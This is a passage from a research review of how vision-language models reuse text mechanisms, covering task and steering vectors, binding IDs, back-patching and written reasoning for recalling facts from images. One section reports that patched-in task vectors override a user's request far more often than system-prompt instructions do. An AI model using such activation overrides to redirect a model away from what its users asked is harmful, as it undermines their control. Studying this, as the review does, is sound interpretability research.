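Wang and Li then found that, in the middle layers, the answer given in each example attended strongly to the odd object in that example's picture, even when the model went on to get the new group wrong. The last token of the prompt hardly attended to those answers or objects until the later layers, by which point the link between answer and object had become less clear. They interpret this to mean that the model infers the task within each example but doesn't reliably apply it to the new group.

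The attention patterns alone don't establish this, because the task could reach the last token indirectly, through positions in between, without the last token attending to the examples in the middle layers. To test the account, Wang and Li altered the model so that in the later layers the last token attended to the example pictures the way the examples' own answers had. This should have helped a lot if weak transfer to the query were the main problem, but accuracy rose by at most about 1.1 percentage points across four models and four benchmarks.

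The accuracy gap is more convincing than the explanation for it. It fits what Luo and colleagues found in Idefics2, where vectors from image examples did worse than vectors from text examples on both text and image queries. A model can therefore form a usable task vector at the last position from either kind of example, but less reliably from images.

### Vectors made from image examples

Task vectors entered research on VLMs mainly as a way to save space, because a single picture can take up hundreds of positions in a prompt. Huang, Mitra and colleagues (2024), in *Multimodal Task Vectors Enable Many-Shot Multimodal In-Context Learning*, compressed hundreds of examples into a set of activations. They ran a VLM on many short prompts, each with a few examples containing images, and averaged the output of every attention head at the last token:

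μ = (1/T) Σₜ z(Iₜ)

Here z(Iₜ) is a head's output for the t-th of T prompts. They then looked for a set of heads for which replacing the outputs with these averages improved the answers to new questions. To find it, they tried random sets and gradually favoured those that worked well.

On VizWiz, a set of questions that blind people asked about their own photographs, this raised Idefics2 from 31.3% to 52.5%, compared with 43.8% for eight examples in the prompt. On OK-VQA, where the questions require knowledge from outside the picture, Idefics2 rose only from 52.4% to 53.0%. Qwen-VL-7B gained 10.4 points on VizWiz and 3.4 on OK-VQA. We would expect smaller gains on OK-VQA if the vectors supply the task and the form of the answer but not the missing facts. Ordinary examples in the prompt didn't help much on OK-VQA either.

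The choice of heads mattered a great deal. When Huang and colleagues adapted the standard method for finding function vectors in text models, Qwen-VL-7B reached only 36.4% on VizWiz, barely above the 35.2% it scored without examples. Their own method reached 45.6%. The later method in *Where and What Matters* (2025) also inserts its vectors only at selected heads.

In *Multimodal Function Vectors for Visual Relations*, Fu, Goldberg and colleagues (2025) had more success with the standard method. They studied relations between objects in a picture, such as "above" or "holding", in OpenFlamingo-4B and Qwen3-VL-4B. Each example gave a picture and the name of one object, and the answer was the object in the chosen relation to it.

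To find the important heads, they ran the model on prompts whose examples didn't share a relation. They replaced one head's output with its average from consistent examples and measured how much more likely the right answer became. The function vector v is the sum of the average outputs of the ten most important heads. They then added v to the activation at the last token of a prompt with no examples:

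h′ = h + v

Qwen3-VL-4B did poorly on held-out objects with either method, scoring 23.3% with the vector and 21.3% with four examples in the prompt. After Fu and colleagues trained the vector on 1,000 more pictures, leaving the model's weights fixed, accuracy rose to 72.2%. OpenFlamingo-4B improved only from 11% to 13.6%.

The trained vector shows that Qwen3-VL-4B can find the right object when its last position receives a suitable signal. It doesn't show that the model forms such a signal from examples, since training could have added information the original vector lacked.

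Fu and colleagues also combined vectors to produce relations they had not extracted, such as "above left". They gave the model a single example, measured how well the vector for each basic relation predicted its answer, and used the results as weights:

v_new = Σₜ wₜ vₜ, with wₜ = P(y | x, vₜ) / Σₛ P(y | x, vₛ)

Accuracy in Qwen3-VL-4B was 45.1% with the combined vector and 28.7% with four examples in the prompt. Evidently, vectors for visual relations can be mixed to some extent, as if they were directions in a common space. But all the experiments used image examples for image queries, so they don't test whether a vector for "above" made from text would work as well.

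### Vectors made from instructions

A task vector can also come from an instruction, without any examples. Luo and colleagues took vectors from short written instructions, such as "The capital city of the country:", and patched them into Idefics2 as it processed images. When scoring ignored capitalization, these vectors did about as well as vectors from five text examples.

That scoring rule seems to matter. In a separate test, the same instructions scored an average of 0.39, compared with 0.51 for text examples in the main experiment. If the separate test scored capitalization, as the main experiment did, then examples help partly by showing how to write the answer. Swapping two pairs of letters in the instructions lowered the average only slightly, to 0.35.

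The researchers then averaged the two kinds of vector:

h = ½ (h_instruction + h_examples)

Averaging the instruction vector with the example vector improved on five examples alone by 18 percentage points. Luo and colleagues suggest that the instruction gives a general definition of the task while the examples clarify the format. Averaging might also help just by reducing noise, even if both vectors encoded the same thing.

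Research on text-only models suggests that the two kinds of vector differ. In *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025) extracted function vectors from instructions and from examples for 50 text tasks. They compared the 20 most important attention heads for each kind and found that only 7 were the same in Llama-3.2-3B and only 4 in Llama-3.1-8B. Two random sets of 20 would usually share none or one, so the overlap was more than expected by chance, but most of the heads were specific to one kind of prompt.

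Adding both vectors generally worked better than adding either one. However, Davidson and colleagues found that in some models, adding the same vector twice helped about as much, so part of the benefit came from adding a stronger vector. Greater strength can't explain the result in Idefics2, because averaging two vectors doesn't make the patch stronger.

Luo and colleagues describe the task vector as invariant to whether the task comes from examples or an instruction. Their patching results support a weaker claim, that the later layers can use a vector from either source. The two vectors could still come from largely different heads, as they do in the Llama models.

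### Overriding a request

Patching can also change the task when the prompt already contains one. For example, the prompt may ask what colour an umbrella is, while the patched vector comes from an instruction to read a sign. Luo and colleagues compared patching with putting the second instruction in the system prompt, the part of the input that sets general rules for the model. They used GPT-4o to judge whether each answer attempted the second task.

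| Kind of conflicting request | Original request only | Second task in system prompt | Second task patched in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content of the picture | 10% | 9% | 36% |
| Format of the answer | 15% | 49% | 59% |
| Creative writing | 8% | 6% | 65% |
| Facts from outside the picture | 15% | 15% | 42% |

The system prompt affected only formatting, probably because a model can often answer a question and follow a formatting rule at the same time. Patching changed the model's behaviour in all four cases, but in two of them the model still did not do the new task more than half the time.

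GPT-4o judged only which task the model attempted, and an answer that attempted both tasks counted as a success. The 42% for outside facts therefore measures how often the model tried to answer the new question, not how often it recalled the right fact.

### How much the text and image vectors have in common

The transfer results do not establish that a VLM represents tasks independently of modality, because the patch always goes into a text token, the final colon, and the answer is always text. The later layers could treat that position much as they would in a text-only model, whatever the prompt contains. Vectors from a VLM's text-only backbone also work on image queries, which fits this explanation.

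Two studies avoid this problem, though they concern concepts instead of tasks. *Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?* (2026) describes adding text-derived emotion vectors at the image tokens of photographs. This made Qwen3-VL much more likely to answer with the matching emotion, and the effect was close to that of image-derived vectors. Yet the cosine similarity between the text and image vectors was only about 0.24. InternVL3.5 and Ministral-3 responded in the same way. Vectors from the two modalities can therefore have similar effects even when they point in quite different directions.

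*Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* (2026) uses steering vectors made from text to change the images that models generate. It covers UniAR, Emu3.5 and Liquid, which can produce both text and images. For seven of eight concepts, there was a range of layers where text vectors had more than 80% of the effect on generated images that image vectors had. The exception was spatial concepts. In Emu3.5 and Liquid, text vectors often worked better than image vectors, but probably only because the image vectors in those models were weak.

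These results make a common code more plausible than the experiments with a final colon do alone. But they don't show that the same vector represents the same concept in both modalities, and work on text-only models gives a reason to doubt that it does.

In *Causality ≠ Invariance*, Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026) extracted function vectors for relations such as "opposite of" from Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 models. They varied only the prompt format, using open questions in English, open questions in another language, and multiple choice. For the same relation, vectors from open questions were nearly perpendicular to vectors from multiple choice.

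The vectors also reflected the format of the examples they were made from. In Llama 3.1 70B, the researchers added a vector for "opposite of" to a prompt ending in the English word "salty". A vector from English examples made "sweet" more likely. One from French examples favoured the beginnings of French words for "sweet", and one from multiple-choice examples favoured an opening bracket.

Opiełka and colleagues then looked for heads whose outputs were similar whenever the relation was the same, regardless of format. Vectors made from these heads favoured "sweet" in all three cases, although their effects were generally smaller. Most of these heads were different from those used to make the function vectors. In each of the four models, the 20 highest-ranked heads of each kind had between zero and four in common.

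If changing from open questions to multiple choice can produce nearly perpendicular vectors in a text model, replacing words with pictures could well do the same in a VLM. The t-SNE plot for Idefics2 suggests otherwise, but its task vectors are whole activations, which also contain whatever the final colons have in common. A VLM may also have both shared and format-specific representations. Some heads might encode "capital of" in much the same way for names and flags, while others, more closely tied to the form of the examples, contribute most to the answer.

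## What visual training keeps and changes in the language model

A VLM can reuse a text mechanism on images only if the mechanism survives visual training. Some adapter-based models keep the language model frozen, so training can't change it. LLaVA and many others update the language model's weights, which could weaken the mechanisms it learned from text or replace them.

### The same task vector before and after

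Luo and colleagues tested whether task vectors survive visual training by giving the same written examples to a VLM and to its text-only backbone. The two models' vectors for the same task had an average cosine similarity of 0.95 for LLaVA-1.5 and Vicuna, and 0.89 for Idefics2 and Mistral.

These figures look less impressive beside the average for mismatched pairs, which was 0.58. All the vectors come from the same kind of position, the final separator, so they share a large component that has little to do with the task. Suppose that every vector has length 1 and consists of a common part and, at right angles to it, a part specific to the task. If the specific parts for different tasks are unrelated, the common part accounts for the whole 0.58. The similarity ρ between the specific parts in LLaVA-1.5 and Vicuna then satisfies

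0.58 + 0.42ρ = 0.95

which gives ρ ≈ 0.88. For Idefics2 and Mistral, the same calculation gives 0.74. This is only a rough estimate, since some of the tasks are related and 0.58 is a single average for both pairs of models. But it suggests that most of the task-specific content survived, with more change in Idefics2 than the raw similarity implies.

The researchers then patched the backbones' vectors into the VLMs during image queries, using the same method as for the VLMs' own vectors.

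| Task | LLaVA-1.5, own vector | LLaVA-1.5, Vicuna's vector | Idefics2, own vector | Idefics2, Mistral's vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital | 0.31 | 0.33 | 0.61 | 0.57 |
| Currency | 0.30 | 0.32 | 0.40 | 0.58 |
| Latin name | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.48 | 0.46 |
| Young | 0.18 | 0.33 | 0.62 | 0.55 |
| Colour | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.54 |
| Flavour | 0.31 | 0.45 | 0.39 | 0.39 |
| Average | 0.32 | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.52 |

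Transfer from a text-only language model to a VLM is stronger evidence of reuse than transfer from text to images within one VLM. A VLM's own vector might work on images because visual training taught the network a new task encoding that covers both modalities. Vicuna and Mistral are text-only models, so their vectors can't depend on visual training. The later layers of the VLMs must still be able to use the encoding that the language model learned from text.

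These results do not show that the backbones' vectors are better. Almost all of the 5-point gain in LLaVA-1.5 comes from flavours and the young of animals, where the model's own vector was no better than the baseline. In Idefics2, a large gain on currencies makes up for losses on capitals and the young of animals.

Transfer between networks also depends on their common origin. Two language models trained separately would probably encode the same task along different directions, so a vector from one would be of little use in the other. LLaVA-1.5 and Idefics2 started from their backbones' weights, and their visual training evidently left these directions mostly unchanged. Qwen2.5-VL would be a harder test of transfer because its multimodal training was very extensive.

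### Steering perception with directions from text

Steering vectors, like task vectors, can transfer from a backbone to its VLM. Researchers add these vectors to a model's activations to strengthen a concept or behaviour. In *Textual Steering Vectors Can Improve Visual Understanding in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Gan, Fu and colleagues (2025) computed steering vectors from text-only backbones and used them on questions about images.

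They collected sentences that contained a word for a concept, such as a spatial relation or a number. Their most effective method took the average activation of those words in the backbone and subtracted the average activation of the other words in the same sentences:

m = mean h(concept words) − mean h(other words)

They then added the result to the VLM's activations at one layer, h′ = h + αm. They chose the layer and the strength α using 500 to 600 questions from each category of CV-Bench, a set of visual questions, and kept another 150 for testing. The table gives accuracy without steering and with the vector added to either the text tokens or the image tokens.

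| Model | Relations, no steering | Relations, text tokens | Relations, image tokens | Counting, no steering | Counting, text tokens | Counting, image tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaliGemma2-3B | 76.0% | 83.3% | 78.7% | 59.3% | 60.0% | 62.0% |
| PaliGemma2-10B | 79.3% | 83.3% | 78.7% | 63.3% | 64.0% | 64.7% |
| Idefics3-8B | 73.3% | 80.0% | 76.7% | 59.3% | 60.0% | 60.7% |

The largest gain, 7.3 points, is 11 questions, so no single result here is reliable. The vectors for spatial relations helped all three models when applied to the words of the prompt, which is the clearest pattern in the results. This is evidence that text mechanisms survive in the VLM. The evidence that image tokens use the same directions is weaker, because steering those tokens helped less with relations and made one model slightly worse.

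The gains were much larger on CLEVR, a set of computer-generated scenes, where the researchers kept the layer and strength they had chosen on CV-Bench. Accuracy on counting questions rose from 59.8% to 94.0% in Idefics3-8B and by 10 to 15 points in the other two models. A 34-point rise on several hundred questions is too large to be chance, but the vector may not have improved counting itself. Before steering, Idefics3-8B scored higher on Super-CLEVR, a harder version, than on CLEVR, so something other than difficulty in counting, perhaps the form of its answers, may have lowered its CLEVR score. The vector may have corrected that problem. On Super-CLEVR, it added only 2 points.

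It is also unclear how much the improvement from steering depends on the concept the vector represents. In PaliGemma2-3B, a vector for attributes such as colour also improved answers about spatial relations. Gan and colleagues mainly used written instructions as the baseline for steering, and these instructions hardly helped. Random vectors of the same length would be a better control for the effect of the concept.

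A smaller experiment tested image tokens more directly. Researchers took a direction for "red" from a sparse autoencoder trained on Gemma-2-9B and added it to PaliGemma2-10B's image tokens at layer 20 while the model viewed a plain yellow-orange image. As the strength increased, the model's preferred colour moved first to orange and then to red. This suggests that a direction learned from text can change how the VLM interprets a visible property. There is no obvious reason for orange to come first if the vector merely promoted the word "red", although the representations of the two colours may overlap.

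### How text models link objects to attributes

There is some evidence that visual training also changes how a language model handles binding, the linking of an object to its attributes in a particular context. An image of a red square and a blue circle contains the same colours and shapes as one of a blue square and a red circle, so a model that only registers which features are present can't tell them apart. Unlike a stored fact, the link between an object and its attributes exists only in the current input, so the model has to represent it in its activations.

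Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, studied prompts that say, for example, that Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand. To say where Bob lives, the model must link him to Thailand and not to France. They proposed that the model attaches the same label, a binding ID, to both members of a pair. For the k-th pair, with entity e and attribute a, the activations are approximately

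Γ_E(e, k) = f_E(e) + b_E(k)

Γ_A(a, k) = f_A(a) + b_A(k)

The f terms represent the content, such as "Bob" or "Thailand", and the b terms represent the binding ID. To answer a question about Bob, the model retrieves the attribute with the same ID as Bob.

If the formula is right, researchers should be able to swap the IDs without changing the content. Feng and Steinhardt estimated the average difference between the first and second IDs, added it to the first country's activations and subtracted it from the second's. In LLaMA-30B, accuracy on the original links fell from at least 99% to 3% or less, as expected if the model now linked Alice to Thailand and Bob to France. Swapping the people's IDs had the same effect. Swapping both the people's and the countries' IDs restored accuracy to at least 97%, because the IDs matched again. Using random vectors instead had almost no effect.

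When Feng and Steinhardt altered the position information so that the two people swapped places, the model's answers hardly changed, which suggests that the binding ID is not simply a token's place in the prompt. They found binding IDs in every sufficiently large Pythia and LLaMA model they examined, but they also described a question-answering task that the model solves by another mechanism.

### A change of strategy after training on images

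In *Seeing to Generalize*, Buzeta, del Rio and colleagues (2026) trained a small 12-layer transformer on text and then on images to see how binding changed. Each problem gives a list of coloured shapes, such as a red circle and a green triangle, then a list that assigns an item to each shape. The question names a colour, and the model must find the shape of that colour and then the item assigned to that shape.

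After training only on text, with at most eight objects per problem, the model was perfect on problems of that size but averaged 37.2% accuracy on longer ones, with up to 32 objects. The researchers then replaced the written list of coloured shapes with pictures, which a frozen vision encoder converted into image tokens. After that, they trained the model on a mixture of text and images, and finally on text alone with more colours and shapes. After these stages, its accuracy on the longer text problems was 69.5%.

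The two models solved the text problems in different ways. The text-only model used a positional strategy. If the question asked about red, it found the position of "red" in the first list, for example second. It separately identified the position of each shape in the second list, then chose the item whose shape was also second, so it didn't need to combine colour and shape in one representation.

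The image-trained models used what Buzeta and colleagues call symbolic binding, which matches content instead of position. They first copied the colour into the activation of the shape next to it. In one version, the model then copied the colour to the shape in the second list and from there to that shape's item, and chose the item that carried the colour named in the question. In another version, the model used the colour to find the shape, then used the shape to find the item.

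To distinguish the strategies causally, the researchers used pairs of prompts for which each strategy predicts a different result. Suppose both prompts ask about red, but red is second in one list and fourth in the other. The researchers copy an activation from the run where red is fourth into the run where it is second. If the activation encodes "fourth", the model should switch to the item for the fourth object. If it encodes "red", the answer should stay the same. By this test, all four text-only models used the positional strategy, while the 11 image-trained models, which spanned three vision encoders, used the symbolic one.

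Attention knockout supported the same conclusion. The researchers blocked attention from each shape in the first list to its colour, which should disrupt a model only if it copies the colour to the shape's position. Accuracy fell by 88 percentage points in one of the image-trained models but did not fall in a text-only model.

The change in strategy is better established than its cause, because image training wasn't the only difference between the two groups. Before seeing any images, the second group had trained on text with meaningless tokens inserted between the objects, which exposed them to longer inputs. That alone raised accuracy on long problems from 37.2% to 57.5%, so 57.5% is arguably the fairer baseline for judging the effect of images. The remaining gain of 12 points has a standard error of about 7.6 if we treat the runs as independent, so it could be due to chance.

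The inserted tokens can't explain the new strategy, because the models were still mostly positional after the tokens were added. Another step before image training might explain it. The researchers also taught the models, first in text, to name the shape that went with a colour and the colour that went with a shape. Models do better at this exercise if they link colour directly to shape, as symbolic binding requires. Comparing the image-trained models with text-only models given the same exercise would show how much the images contributed.

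Buzeta and colleagues also compared released Qwen models with their VLM versions. In this task, the prompt might say that John likes oranges and lives in Mumbai, then ask where the person who likes oranges lives. The prompt can contain up to 400 such links. The last two columns of the table give the ratio of symbolic to positional effects in a separate causal test.

| Generation | Accuracy, text model | Accuracy, VLM | Ratio, text model | Ratio, VLM |
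|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 | 30.6% | 30.8% | 1.38 | 1.50 |
| Qwen2.5 | 34.5% | 39.9% | 1.22 | 1.28 |
| Qwen3 | 48.2% | 63.5% | 1.82 | 2.46 |

All three VLMs relied more on content than their text-only relatives did, but this was only loosely related to accuracy. Reliance on content rose more in Qwen2 than in Qwen2.5, yet only Qwen2.5 became noticeably more accurate. The text-only models and the VLMs may also differ in their training on text. Still, at least on this task, visual training did not make the language model worse at handling text.

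### Binding within an image

Buzeta and colleagues suggest that images discourage positional binding because an object can appear anywhere in a picture. However, at least one VLM uses location to link features in images. Assouel, Campbell and Webb (2025), in *Visual symbolic mechanisms*, found that Qwen2-VL-7B represents each object's place in an image with an index that doesn't depend on what the object is. They call the index symbolic for this reason, but it would count as positional in Buzeta and colleagues' terms.

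Assouel and colleagues found two groups of attention heads that work at the last token of the prompt. Heads in roughly layers 18 to 21 determine the index of the object the model is about to describe. Heads in layers 21 to 27 then use the index to find the right image tokens and retrieve the object's features.

To test the index, they showed the model four coloured shapes in a grid and asked for the colour of one of them. They then exchanged the indices of two shapes much as Feng and Steinhardt had exchanged binding IDs. This time they changed the image tokens' keys, the vectors that attention uses to decide where to look:

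K_A′ = K_A + D and K_B′ = K_B − D

Here D is the average difference between keys at locations B and A. When the researchers did this from layer 21 onwards, the model gave the colour of the other shape in 93% to 99% of cases, depending on the pair of locations. The intervention was much less effective in earlier layers.

Arbitrary placement alone doesn't explain why the small transformers became symbolic, because location can serve as an index in images. Another possible explanation is that one image token can represent both redness and roundness, while "red" and "circle" are separate tokens in text. Copying the colour into the shape's activation would represent the text in a form similar to the one the model had learned for pictures.

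An index of this kind could come from the language model or from the vision encoder. In *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models*, Cui, Prakash and colleagues (2026) traced its origin in five VLMs from the Qwen, Gemma and Pixtral families. They showed the models images of three objects in a row or column and asked, for example, for the colour of the square to the left of the green one.

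In Qwen2-VL-7B, researchers swapped the image tokens of the left and right squares for tokens from another image, chosen so that each colour stayed in place but the position information switched sides. Swapping only the tokens that covered the squares didn't reliably change the answer. When they also swapped the tokens for the strips of background around the squares, the model named the colour on the wrong side. This worked even on the projector's output, before the language model had processed anything, so the vision encoder must have supplied the position information and spread it well beyond the objects.

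Cui and colleagues then removed this information by replacing each square's tokens with those of a same-coloured square shown alone in the centre of an image, and taking the background from an empty image. Accuracy dropped substantially but stayed above chance. Exchanging the squares' tokens alone now changed the answer, but only in layers 11 to 20. The backbone had evidently built its own index on the objects' tokens, much as language models do for words.

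So the VLM keeps a mechanism like the one for text, but uses it little when the vision encoder has already done the same work. A text mechanism may look unimportant for images only because the input makes it unnecessary, even though the model still has it. The experiment does not show whether the backbone builds these indices with the same attention heads that it uses for text.

Tests on photographs suggest that the vision encoder's signal is important. Cui and colleagues strengthened the directions for position in all the image tokens and asked the models whether one object was left of, right of, above or below another. Qwen2-VL-2B's accuracy rose from 60% to 82%, compared with 65% when they strengthened random directions. Gemma-3-4B's rose from 53% to 72%, compared with 57% for random directions. They chose the strength separately for each question, which probably inflates all the gains,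 including those from random directions. They report that the gains persist when they choose the strength on separate data.

### Whether the facts survive

A language model could keep its task vectors and its ability to bind during visual training but lose some of its stored facts. The most direct test for this loss would be to ask a VLM and its original backbone the same questions, naming the entity in both cases. The main benchmarks of the recall gap don't include this comparison.

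Visual training preserves some factual knowledge, since LLaVA-1.5 could still name nearly all the capitals when given the countries' names. But capitals are among the best-known facts, and models may lose rarer ones more easily.

Evidence on broader knowledge is mixed. Qin, Varghese and colleagues (2025), cited by Cui and colleagues, conclude that visual training helps a model use its taxonomic knowledge, such as that a robin is a bird, without fundamentally changing it. Buzeta and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which a VLM kept or improved its backbone's performance on language understanding, mathematics, coding and reasoning. They also cite Ratzlaff and colleagues (2025), who found that visual training in LLaVA-style models improved or harmed performance on text depending on the backbone, and sometimes made mathematical reasoning worse.

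A model can forget particular facts, such as a musician's birthplace, without scoring lower on general benchmarks of this kind, because it may also have improved at reasoning or following instructions.

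## What restores recall from images

If a VLM keeps the facts its language model learned from text, some intervention should make them available when the model is given a picture of the entity. The remedies also help test explanations of the recall gap, because those explanations predict different results. If the entity's representation forms too late, or leaves too few layers to retrieve a fact, moving it to an earlier layer should help. If image tokens already identify the entity but in a form the early MLP sublayers can't use, moving their representations earlier might help little, while a better projector could solve the problem. Getting the model to write the entity's name should help in every case.

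### Copying later activations into earlier layers

Nikankin and colleagues tried back-patching on their five tasks. In the first run, the model processes the picture and question normally while the researchers save the image tokens' activations in one, three or five consecutive layers, centred on a source layer s. In the second run, they give the model the same input but overwrite the activations around an earlier destination layer d:

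h_i(d + j) ← h_i(s + j)

Here i ranges over every image position and j over every layer in the window. The model then finishes the second run as usual, without any training.

The researchers searched for the best pair of layers for each model and task. They describe copying from layers in the upper half of the network into layers in the lower half, which gives several hundred combinations. The actual search must have been somewhat wider, because the best setting for factual recall in the 28-layer Qwen2-VL-7B copied layer 11, which is in the lower half, into layer 6.

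Accuracy on the image tasks rose by 4.6 percentage points on average, closing about 32% of the gap with text. Much of this increase came from a 17.8-point gain for Pixtral-12B on judging the sentiment of a scene. The other 14 combinations of model and task gained about 3.7 points on average. Factual recall improved least of the five tasks.

| Model | Recall from name | Recall from photograph | Gain from back-patching | Share of gap closed |
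|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 73.5% | 68.1% | 0.3 points | 6% |
| Pixtral-12B | 83.4% | 45.0% | 2.4 points | 6% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 80.7% | 66.5% | 1.8 points | 13% |

Even these gains may be partly due to the search over settings. Suppose back-patching switched 5% of the answers between right and wrong, with either direction equally likely. With 1,265 photographs, the change in accuracy would have a standard error of √(0.05/1265) ≈ 0.006, or 0.6 points. The best of 100 independent settings would show a gain of about 1.6 points by chance. This is only an illustration, because real settings are not independent and many reduce accuracy. Still, the gain for Qwen2-VL-7B amounts to about four photographs.

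Back-patching did better on VQAv2, the general set of questions about photographs. On 3,000 questions, accuracy rose by 3.2 points for Qwen2-VL-7B, 4.0 for Pixtral-12B and 4.6 for Gemma-3-12B. The method can therefore help on more than artificial tasks, despite its weak effect on factual recall.

### What the small factual gain implies

Back-patching gives the network extra processing as well as earlier access to text-like image tokens. To separate these effects, Nikankin and colleagues also back-patched the written versions of the tasks, where the tokens are text from the start and any gain must come from extra processing. The gain was smaller for text than for images in roughly 79% of cases. However, text accuracy was usually higher to begin with, which left less room for improvement and may have biased the comparison towards images.

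The exception was factual recall, where back-patching in Qwen2-VL-7B and Gemma-3-12B helped the text version more than the image version for over half of the layer pairs, even though the text version started with higher accuracy. Extra processing alone could therefore explain the small factual gains in these two models, without better alignment with text.

The best destination layers also suggest that timing is not the only obstacle to factual recall. In Gemma-3-12B, back-patching worked best into layer 3 or 5 for counting, arithmetic and sentiment, but into layer 20 for factual recall. In Pixtral-12B, the best layer for factual recall was 18. If the only problem were that entity representations form too late for the early MLP sublayers, copying them into those layers should have worked best.

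A mismatch in form fits this result better. The early sublayers learned to process names as they appear in the first few layers, and an image token from layer 34 may suit them no better than one straight from the projector. Repeating back-patching up to ten times also lowered accuracy after the first round in all but one model-task combination. Nikankin and colleagues attribute the drop to activations becoming increasingly unlike those the network's weights can handle.

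But the test doesn't rule out timing as an explanation, because some of the errors may have occurred when the model never identified the entity, which back-patching can't fix. Venhoff and colleagues tested back-patching on LLaVA models using only entities the models named correctly. It did no better than inserting the backbone's vectors at random positions, but they tried only a narrow choice of layers. A full search over layers, using only entities the model can name, would be a much better test.

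Nikankin and colleagues suggest that the network may need more processing at the question's tokens to identify entities. Salazar and colleagues found that information for naming objects bypasses the question's tokens in Qwen3-VL-4B and InternVL3.5-4B, which gives some reason to doubt this. However, they tested everyday objects, and the information might take a different route for a question about a person's birthplace.

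Another possibility is that image tokens gain little new information in later layers. Shanbhag, Mandala and colleagues (2026), in *Process then Retrieve*, found that image tokens in PaliGemma-3B changed only slightly from one layer to the next. Copying activations from layers 2 to 4 into layers 15 to 17 shifted the model's predictions by a KL divergence of 0.20 for image tokens, compared with 34.23 for text. The small shift is weak evidence that the image tokens stay the same, because the text positions may already have read most of what they need from the image by layer 15. This possibility also wouldn't explain the result for Qwen2-VL-7B, whose image tokens change a great deal across layers.

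### Writing the name before answering

Venhoff and colleagues tried a remedy that needs no access to the network's activations. They prompted each VLM to describe the image, identify the entity and summarise background knowledge about it in three or four sentences before answering. The text-only backbones, whose prompts already named the entity, wrote two or three sentences of background knowledge.

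Suppose a VLM writes "Perito Moreno Glacier" and then has to name the country. The words it has written enter the first layer as ordinary word embeddings. The early MLP sublayers can retrieve facts about the glacier at the last token of its name, and attention in the upper layers can carry "Argentina" to the answer. An improvement in recall would fit all the explanations of the gap and couldn't show which is correct, because writing the name both puts it in a familiar form and makes it available from the first layer.

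The table shows accuracy with written reasoning and how it changed. The gap is accuracy with the name minus accuracy with the picture, in percentage points, so a negative gap means accuracy was higher with the picture.

| Model | From picture, with reasoning | Change from picture | Change from name | Gap without reasoning | Gap with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 18% | −1 | +5 | 11 | 17 |
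| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 37% | +9 | +1 | 16 | 8 |
| LLaVA-NEXT-8B | 30% | +6 | +4 | 17 | 15 |
| LLaVA-MORE-8B | 28% | +5 | +5 | 18 | 18 |
| Pixtral-12B | 48% | +12 | +4 | 5 | −3 |
| Pixtral-Large-124B | 71% | +15 | +4 | 12 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 43% | +15 | +5 | 2 | −8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 56% | +3 | +3 | −4 | −4 |
| Llama-3.2-Vision-11B | 40% | +9 | +6 | 5 | 2 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 46% | +6 | +1 | 0 | −5 |
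| Gemma-3-27B | 57% | +11 | +7 | 0 | −4 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 70% | +7 | +4 | 3 | 0 |
| GPT-4o | 79% | +6 | +2 | 4 | 0 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 77% | +6 | +4 | 4 | 2 |

Reasoning helped more with the picture version than with the name version in 11 of the 14 models. The clearest cases are Pixtral-Large, which almost closed a 12-point gap, and LLaVA-1.5-13B, which halved a 16-point gap while its backbone hardly improved. When they reasoned in writing, these models could evidently recall many facts that they had failed to recall directly from the picture.

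Repairing that link does not explain all of the improvement. Gemma-3-27B gained 11 points despite having no gap, and Qwen2.5-VL-7B gained 15 points with a gap of only 2. Some failures of recall can occur even when the gap is near zero, but the prompt may also help in other ways, for example by getting the model to use visual clues to the answer. One could isolate the effect of the name by asking the same VLM to reason about the picture in writing without naming the entity.

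### Why some models gain little

LLaVA-MORE improved no more than its backbone, and LLaVA-1.5-7B dropped by a point, which could easily be chance. Venhoff and colleagues report that reasoning often made LLaVA-1.5-7B's responses less structured. The model may therefore have lost credit for not following the answer format, although its text-only backbone gained 5 points with a similar format.

Both models failed to benefit even though they had named every entity in the test when asked directly. With a longer prompt, they may describe "a glacier beside a lake" without naming it, name the wrong glacier, or write the right name and then fail to use it. Venhoff and colleagues don't report how often the written reasoning contained the correct name, which would help distinguish these failures.

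Experiments on newer models suggest that a general description of an image does little on its own to help a model identify what it shows. Min and colleagues took questions that Qwen3.5-9B, Gemma-4-12B, Qwen3.8-27B and Muse Glimmer 30B could answer in some attempts but not others. They interrupted the reasoning in a failed attempt just before the model first proposed a wrong entity, inserted some text, and let the model continue. A general description of the picture raised the rate of correct identification by 2.1 points over inserting nothing. A distinctive clue, such as the keys that traditionally identify Saint Peter in paintings, raised it by 13.3 points. When they inserted the text after the wrong name instead, the clue still raised the rate by 7.2 points, but the description did not help.

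These clues were unusually informative because Min and colleagues kept only those that let another language model name the entity without seeing the picture. They excluded any clue that stated the name. The experiment therefore partly measures recall from text, since a model can recall Saint Peter from written words about keys without further help from the image. Written reasoning should help with pictures for roughly the same reason.

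Better reasoning alone is not enough to restore recall from images. In *Pushing on Multilingual Reasoning Models with Language-Mixed Chain-of-Thought*, a 2025 paper on Korean reasoning models, training Gemma-3-12B on text-only reasoning improved its answers to visual questions that needed reasoning. The training helped little or not at all on K-Viscuit, a multiple-choice benchmark that mainly tests knowledge. The result doesn't show whether the model failed to recognise what was in the pictures, lacked the facts or couldn't connect the two.

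Models may also reason less when information arrives as an image. *Reading, Not Thinking* (2026) reports that models wrote much shorter responses when they received a written question as an image. To fix this, the researchers collected a model's correct reasoning from the text version and trained the same model to produce it from the image version. They used mathematics and exam questions, so the experiment doesn't test recall about pictured entities. The same method could train a VLM to write the same things about Stonehenge when it sees a photograph as when it reads the name.

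Ashok and colleagues argue that writing the name first is only a partial solution. It uses extra tokens, and the model can leave out the relevant entity when a picture contains several. LLaVA may be especially prone to this omission because it encodes the image without regard to the question. Relying on a written description can also lead a model to follow the text over the image when the two conflict. The extra tokens matter less for models that already reason at length, but these models can still omit or misidentify the entity.

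### What more visual training might change

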